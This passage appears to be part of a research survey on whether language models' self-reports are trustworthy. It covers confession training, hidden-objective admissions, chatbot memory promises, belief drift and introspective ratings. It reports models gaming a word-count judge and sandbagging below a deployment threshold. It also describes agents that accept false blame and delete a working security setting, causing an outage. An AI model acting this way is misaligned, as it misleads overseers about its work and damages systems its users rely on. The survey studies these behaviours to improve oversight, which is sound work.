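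The hidden objectives were also in the prompt, not in the model's weights, so the model could admit them by repeating what it had read. A further test supports this interpretation. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model conversations that the original GPT-4.1 had produced, it still detected hidden objectives with a score of 0.90, nearly as well as it did when reporting on its own conduct. Li and colleagues caution that the method may not work for objectives that a model acquires in training, especially if the model cannot put them into words.

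### A separate reward for confession

OpenAI introduced a different approach, *confessions*, in December 2025. After the model answers a request, a further message prompts it to list the requirements that a good answer should have met, state whether its answer met each one, and note any uncertainties. A second model judges this report only for honesty, and its verdict does not affect the reward for the original answer.

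*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in and still keep what they gained. For instance, a model that cheats on a programming task keeps the reward for passing the tests and earns another for saying that it cheated.

The judge can make mistakes, so the method depends on honesty being more likely than lying to earn the reward. If a false denial fools the judge 50% of the time, and an honest confession with evidence convinces it 80% of the time, the model does better by confessing. The researchers argue that confessing will usually be the better option, because a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how it did so, and the judge has only one claim to check.

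They tested the idea by having a model write text with a set number of words in each sentence, scored by a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the count was right. As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers. But the confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%. In one confession, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences and that the first did not appear to have 12 words.

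On tests unlike the training tasks, confession training made models more likely to report that a specific bad behaviour had caused them to break a requirement. Before training, they more often reported being unsure. The change may reflect greater care or thoroughness as much as greater honesty, since an uncertain model is not necessarily hiding anything.

Results got worse on one test, in which models read that developers would not deploy them if they scored above 50%. This gave them a reason to fail on purpose. After training, models often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that they had done so to stay below the threshold. In other tests, which measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor often did worse when it read the confession than when it read the model's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues also found that models failed to confess more often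 when they had misunderstood the task than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

A confessing model can draw on its activations from the original answer, which might give it information that an outsider lacks. The researchers have not yet compared the model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be small.

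### Reports that nobody rewards

Further training can change how often a model admits failures, even after it has learned to admit them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took small models that already reported many of their failures and trained them further on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded the models only for solving the puzzle.

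They ran the same training 20 times on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, varying little more than the random choices. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even changes in how the computer rounded numbers could change the results greatly. On average, the models admitted 63% of their failures, only slightly less than the 68% before this training, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss how much the models differed.

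This kind of instability also occurs in behavior other than admissions. The phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of a model's answers when training did not specify when to use it. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

Feng and colleagues made admissions much more consistent by penalising drift from the starting model on failed answers. The penalty reduced puzzle performance in the 1.5-billion-weight models, though a larger model improved slightly. It preserves the reporting itself, whereas Guo and colleagues' penalty preserves behaviour so that explanations can continue to match it.

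Another option, used in *Split Personality Training* (2026), is to put the reporter in a separate adapter that is switched off during the model's normal work. Training the reporter then cannot change how the model behaves, but the adapter could become outdated when developers change the main model.

Asking a model for a separate report without any training may not produce an independent one. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a record that the model fills in while writing its answer. In a scenario about hiding an unfinished action, the record mirrored the answer.

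### Whether rewards for admission produce false ones

The methods differ most in how they treat a model with nothing to admit.

| Method | What training rewards | When "nothing to report" is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' explanations | Matching how an earlier version responded to a change in its input | Whenever the change made no difference |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Saying correctly whether the last answer was true | In half the examples |
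| Confessions | An account that a judge considers honest | Whenever the judge accepts that the answer met every requirement |
| Introspection adapters | Describing a behaviour that researchers trained in | Never |

Introspection adapters have the clearest incentive to invent, but confessions could have one too. A judge can check one admitted fault fairly easily, whereas confirming that an answer has no faults means checking everything. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that it broke a rule, and the judge accepts reports at these rates:

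| | If it broke the rule | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits a breach | 90% | 60% |
| The model denies a breach | 50% | 70% |

Admitting the breach earns the reward with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, and denying it does so with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The model therefore does better by admitting a breach that it thinks probably did not happen. A proper scoring rule would remove this incentive by rewarding the model for stating its estimate of 30%, but only if someone could later establish whether the breach happened.

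OpenAI's results show little sign of this so far. When models had behaved well, they mostly said so or did not mention the bad behaviour. Training changed this only a little, though false admissions increased slightly on some tests. The judge also tended to rate longer confessions higher, and these give a model more opportunities to claim a fault.

Self-report fine-tuning produced more false admissions than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 0–1%, but their detailed counts show 43 false admissions in 800 trials where the model had no hidden objective, or 5.4%. All 43 came from the two tutoring tasks, where the rate was about 11%. The detailed counts match the scores for a second wording of the question about hidden objectives. The original model made only one false admission on the same question. The training may have caused the increase by teaching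 the model that it often gives false answers, even though half the examples rewarded it for saying that its answer was true.

These false admissions would matter more if hidden objectives were rare. If only 10 models in 1,000 had one, the same rates would produce about 10 true admissions and 53 false ones.

False admissions may also depend on the model researchers start from. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that introspection was unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers often use to build models with hidden behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues used the same model for most of their introspection adapters, so some of the invented reports they found may come from this weakness. Unless researchers measure a model's false admissions before training it to admit things, they cannot tell how many the training added.

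Accusations can also produce false admissions, sometimes with practical consequences. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models correct work and then blamed it for a fault. The models could see records supporting the work but could not check the facts that would settle whether it was at fault. In one case, someone blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent recognises that deleting the setting would disable secure access to the site, but deletes it anyway and causes an outage.

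The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then act on it, while stronger ones often found evidence that the work was right and changed it anyway. A confession judge that accepted a false admission of blame would reward the model for agreeing with its accuser. Mao and colleagues found that a simple rule about evidence suppressed the false confessions. A separate check on the agents' actions reduced the damage by 74%.

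## What deployed chatbots say about their own learning and inner states

When a user corrects a chatbot, it may reply, "Thank you, I've learned from this," or "I'll remember that." In a controlled experiment, researchers know what has changed in a model and can judge whether such a statement is true. A user can't see inside the model, but can often find out whether the software around it saved anything.

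### When "I'll remember that" is true

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares using that feature to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which builds memories from past chats, and in June 2026 it launched a new memory system based on that process. ChatGPT can therefore say "I'll remember that" before the software has saved anything, and the statement may still come true.

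A chatbot that says it will remember something won't always do so. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. If ordinary use resembled these tests, ChatGPT would still fail to recall about one fact in six.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude saves topics during a conversation, either on its own or when the user asks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves nothing from incognito chats or while the user has paused memory, and it never saves certain information, such as financial account numbers, even on request. Claude's promise to remember something can therefore be true or false depending on the type of chat, the memory setting and the information involved.

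| What the chatbot says | What would make it true | When it is false or empty |
|---|---|---|
| "I've saved that to memory" | A saved note already exists | False if the software has written nothing, even if it does so later |
| "I'll remember that you're vegetarian" | A later chat about recipes takes it into account | False in a temporary chat, or if saving or recall fails |
| "I've learned from this conversation" | Its later answers in the conversation change | False if it means that the model's weights have changed |
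| "I'll try to do better" | Unclear | Empty unless it specifies what will be different, and when |

In Axios' *ChatGPT shares its Yom Kippur reflections* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to imagine atoning for the harm it had caused. The reply included a request for "forgiveness, reflection, and a chance to do better", but it named no change in ChatGPT's answers, so nobody could check later whether it had done better.

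Whether a chatbot's denial of learning is true also depends on the product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes logged chats in which users assumed that a model could recall earlier sessions. In one chat, the model corrected the user, explaining that each interaction was "stateless". In 2025, Anthropic's *System Prompts* instructed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to tell dissatisfied users that Claude "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation". This was true for a product without memory but would be false for a user who now has memory switched on. A model can give either answer without examining itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking where a product stores information and under what policy, rather than whether the model "remembers me".

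Chatbots also save a great deal that nobody asked them to remember, so a chatbot may well be storing something even when it has not promised to. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law. Only 4% of the entries followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but not enough to account for most of the other 96%.

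About 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. Other systems also store what the software has concluded about a user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes an assistant, GAIA, that excludes its own claims from its evidence so that it does not later treat guesses as facts. Without such a rule, a chatbot could wrongly say, "I've learned that you're anxious about work," save the statement, and treat it as true in later chats.

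Users of AI companions describe similar problems. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user had to correct a romantic past that the AI had invented for a character. The user also complained that the AI still treated them as guarded after they had begun to speak openly.

A simple design prevents some false promises. Like the redesigned learning detector, the voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) checks before it reports, saying it has saved something only after the software confirms the write. It also separates lasting facts from temporary ones, so "I usually spend forty dollars" goes into the user's profile, while "only sixty tonight" stays with that evening's task.

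### Giving way without changing, and changing without saying so

A chatbot that says "you're right" may not change its behavior, as Lin and colleagues found with clarified requests. It may also overcorrect, like the models that damaged correct work when Mao and colleagues blamed them. Developers can also make a model more agreeable without meaning to. Fortune reported that a series of updates in 2025 made GPT-4o so enthusiastic that users complained, and OpenAI began fixing it. Such a model's agreement is weak evidence that an objection changed anything.

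Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a model's stated beliefs and its behaviour separately. They asked the model about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, had it talk to another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. To measure stated belief, they had the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they had it choose an action or a simulated software tool, and GPT-5 mini judged which position the choice implied. The table shows how often each measure changed.

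| | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after persuasion with facts | Behaviour after persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Someone who relied on what the models said would overestimate how often GPT-5's behaviour changed and underestimate how often Claude's did. In longer persuasion tests, stated beliefs changed early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

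Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour largely follow changes in stated belief, but the overall rates cannot establish this because they do not show whether the same questions changed on both measures. GPT-5's two rates after debate add up to 95.3%, so it is possible that no question changed on both. After persuasion they add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the questions must have changed on both, if the researchers used the same questions for each measure.

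Models also changed when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions and 23.3% of the actions it chose. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated positions but 25.6% of its actions, so a user who asked only for its opinions would have missed much of the change.

It would be hard for a model to identify what had changed its position. In a smaller test with three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position about 90% of the time, whether the researchers showed it the full texts, hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, or showed it only those sentences. If Grok 4 had attributed the change to a particular argument, that explanation would probably have been wrong, since its position also changed without that argument.

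The main results lack a control in which the model answers the same question twice with nothing in between, so some of the changes may be random. The other speaker was a model rather than a user with an objection, and the tested model may have been right to accept some of its arguments. The researchers tested each model immediately, with the whole exchange still in its context window. Changes within a conversation are much weaker evidence of belief than Slocum and colleagues' tests of how deeply a model holds a planted fact.

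A wrong objection gives a clearer test. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees. The user then asks it to address a letter to the Australian parliament. If it writes "Canberra", it has agreed only in words. If it writes "Sydney", the objection has changed what it does in this conversation. Repeating the request in a new conversation, first with saved notes and then without them, would show whether the change lasts and where the system stores it. Researchers would also need to try correct objections, because the chatbot should give way to those.

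### What companies teach models to say about themselves

Companies can decide in advance how a model describes itself. In 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to treat innocuous questions about their preferences or experiences as hypothetical, without saying so. A user who asked what Claude enjoyed could not have known from the answer that Claude was treating the question this way. Anthropic also instructed the models to treat Claude's consciousness as an open question.

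DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, argues that training has taught many models to deny having an inner life. DeTure analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 for each, in three steps:

1. The model says which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment.
2. It writes a response to that prompt.
3. It describes the quality of its thinking during the task and rates it on 16 scales, such as from "simulated" to "authentic".

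Other models labelled the answers, and people checked a sample. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first answers and denied having experiences in 18.0% of final ones. Most models (84 of 115) made these denials in no more than 25% of conversations at either point. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made them in 82–95% of conversations at both points, while Meta's Llama models made almost none. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of first answers and denied having experiences in 85% of final ones.

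These differences are good evidence that such answers depend on how a company builds its model. All these systems generate text in broadly similar ways, and it would be surprising if their inner lives differed as much as their answers. DeTure infers that training causes the denials from the fact that they cluster by company, but does not compare any model before and after that training. OLMo 2, which made denials 82–87% of the time, would be a good first model to compare in this way, because its developer publishes versions from different stages of training.

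DeTure also found that when a model denied having preferences at the start of a conversation, it made a denial at the end 57% of the time, compared with 13% in the other conversations. Pooling very different models would produce a gap like this even if the first answer had no effect on the last, because Qwen models make both denials and Llama models make neither. The first answer was also still in the context window, so a model might have stayed consistent with it.

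The claim that the denials are false is weaker still. DeTure calls them "trained misrepresentation", partly because the models choose a writing prompt after denying that they have preferences. But they choose one because someone asked them to, and philosophers dispute whether that amounts to having a preference. DeTure also argues that these models are drawn to themes close to consciousness, such as thresholds and forgotten archives. That analysis covered 100 prompts from models that had made denials and none from the others, so it can't show that the themes are unusual. Models that made denials chose prompts about consciousness less often than the others, 30.8% of the time against 53.2%.

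DeTure acknowledges that the test measures whether a model's statements are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. The test also counts "the question is genuinely uncertain" as the same kind of answer as "I have no preferences". DeTure proposes an experiment, not yet run, to check whether training a model to deny experiences also makes its other self-reports less reliable. Such an effect would matter for reports of learning. Macar and colleagues provide some support for the idea, having found that Gemma reported more injections when they weakened its tendency to refuse requests.

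### What a number from 0 to 9 measures

Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state with a number, for example when they assess its welfare. The rating is useful only if it reflects the model's state before the question, even though a number looks more precise than a sentence.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left these questions and ratings out of the rest of the conversation, so earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

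They compared the ratings with probes of the model's activations. To build the happiness probe, they had each model answer neutral questions as a happy character and as a sad one, and took the difference between its average activations in the two roles. They then read the probe twice, once over the model's reply before the rating question and once at the start of its answer to that question.

Over the ten turns, the models' average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for the same states fell. Within a turn, a rise of one standard deviation in the probe reading before the question was associated with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For the reading after the question, the associated rise in the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. The link between this later reading and the rating was positive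 and statistically significant in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and state, where the probe reading explained on average only 13.6% of the variation in the ratings.

The question moved the probe reading by about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with a reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state disturbs it. But a question about the length of the previous reply, which also asked for a number, moved the reading just as far. The model may be in a different state when it is about to print a digit than when it is about to write a paragraph. Either way, a reading taken after the question is a poor guide to the state before it.

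The ratings depended at least partly on the models' activations. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. By Comșa and Shanahan's definition, this causal link might count as introspection. But the ratings did not distinguish well between states. A rating was most closely linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 cases, and choosing among the four probes at random would give 8 on average. The models' ratings of themselves were also linked almost as strongly to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models were better at separating themselves from the user but no better at reporting the specific state.

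The probes may measure the emotion in the text rather than any lasting state, because the researchers built them from characters that the models played. The probe reading taken after the question comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly detect the rating itself. The experiment also used only one wording for each state, did not let the models reason before answering, and included none of the largest models. Still, it shows that anyone who asks a chatbot "how much did you learn from this, from 0 to 9?" would need a measure of learning taken before the question.

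### A proposal to make self-reports usable

Before most of these experiments, Perez and Long argued in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) that language models' statements about pain or desire were no evidence of either. A model can copy such statements from human writing, or learn them because human evaluators reward them. But people's reports are a major source of evidence about human experience, so Perez and Long looked for a way to make models' reports more informative.

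Ethan Perez and Robert Long (2023) propose training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can check, such as whether it can answer questions on a given topic, which tools it can use, or which part of a text most influenced its answer. Researchers would leave some kinds of question out of training and test the model on those. If it did well, they would ask it about states that nobody can check, such as whether it has desires. Perez and Long hope that a model that has learned to apply "uncertain" to itself correctly will do the same with "pain".

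As safeguards, developers would remove writing about consciousness from the training text, or measure how much it affected the answers. They would ask leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You aren't conscious, right?", to catch a model that merely agrees. They would also look for internal states that could plausibly cause the reports.

Another safeguard is a control model trained on similar questions about the world but none about itself. Suppose the trained model says that it has desires in 30% of conversations and the control model does so in 20%. The ratio is 1.5, and Perez and Long would count any ratio above 1 as evidence that introspection supports the claim. But the ratio could also rise because the model learned in training to say yes to questions about itself. To prevent this, the training would need many questions to which the correct answer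 is "no" or "nothing", as with introspection adapters.

Later experiments support parts of the proposal. Plunkett and colleagues showed that training a model on some preferences improves its reports of others, and Binder and colleagues found that trained models could predict some of their own behaviour better than another model could. Results are much less encouraging when the model must answer a different kind of question. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter, for example, failed on news. Going from reports of known abilities to reports of pain is a far larger step, and nobody can check whether a model's reports of pain are correct.

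Training may also change the states it is supposed to reveal, as Perez and Long recognise. Guo and colleagues later found that training models to explain their behaviour changed that behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi's models had no special training in introspection, so their results don't refute the proposal. But the results suggest that researchers should also measure a state before they ask about it, and check that the report follows that state more closely than it follows other states.

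### How much weight to give them

One argument for giving such reports some weight is that researchers use self-reports to study consciousness in people. In a survey of consciousness scientists that Perez and Long cite, the four most popular measures of conscious perception all relied on what people report. Only 3% of the scientists ruled out conscious machines, now or in the future. If a model had morally important states, a report might be one of the few signs of them, and ignoring every report would mean missing that sign. The steering results also show that a model's internal state can affect what it says about itself.

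The case against treating these reports as evidence is that a report is evidence of a state only if the model is more likely to make it when the state is present than when it is absent. A model that follows an instruction to answer hypothetically, or has learned always to deny experience, would give the same answer either way. People who think only living things can be conscious could not count any machine's report as evidence. Someone who accepts that machines might be conscious could still give no weight to a sentence that appears thousands of times in the training text.

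For current chatbots, the case against trusting these reports is stronger. Researchers can test whether changed models report learning more often than unchanged ones, but they can't test reports of pain this way because they have no models that they know to be in pain or free of it. Any trust in reports of pain has to come from the model's accuracy on other questions about itself, and so far that accuracy has not carried over well. An unusual report could still be a reason to investigate, particularly if the model keeps giving it when researchers ask leading questions in both directions.

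Watching deployed chatbots can't tell us how often they falsely report learning. People who complain online that a chatbot didn't keep its promise are not a random sample of users, and nobody knows how many promises chatbots kept. Outsiders could get a better estimate by opening many test accounts, telling the chatbot invented facts, recording its promises, and asking about the facts in new chats. They would also need to ask the same questions from accounts where they had never mentioned the facts, to see how often the chatbot guesses correctly.

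Users can no longer verify ChatGPT's promise to remember something just by checking its saved memories, as the user who complained on OpenAI's forum did. OpenAI now says that the memory summary may omit details ChatGPT can still use, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. If the information is missing, the promise may have been false, or the information may be stored where the user can't see it.

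Even a well-run test with many accounts would measure only what the whole product retains. Outsiders can't compare a commercial model's weights before and after an update, or question an unchanged copy. If ChatGPT answers differently next month, the cause might be a saved note, a new instruction from OpenAI, or further training, and the change may be unrelated to the user's correction.
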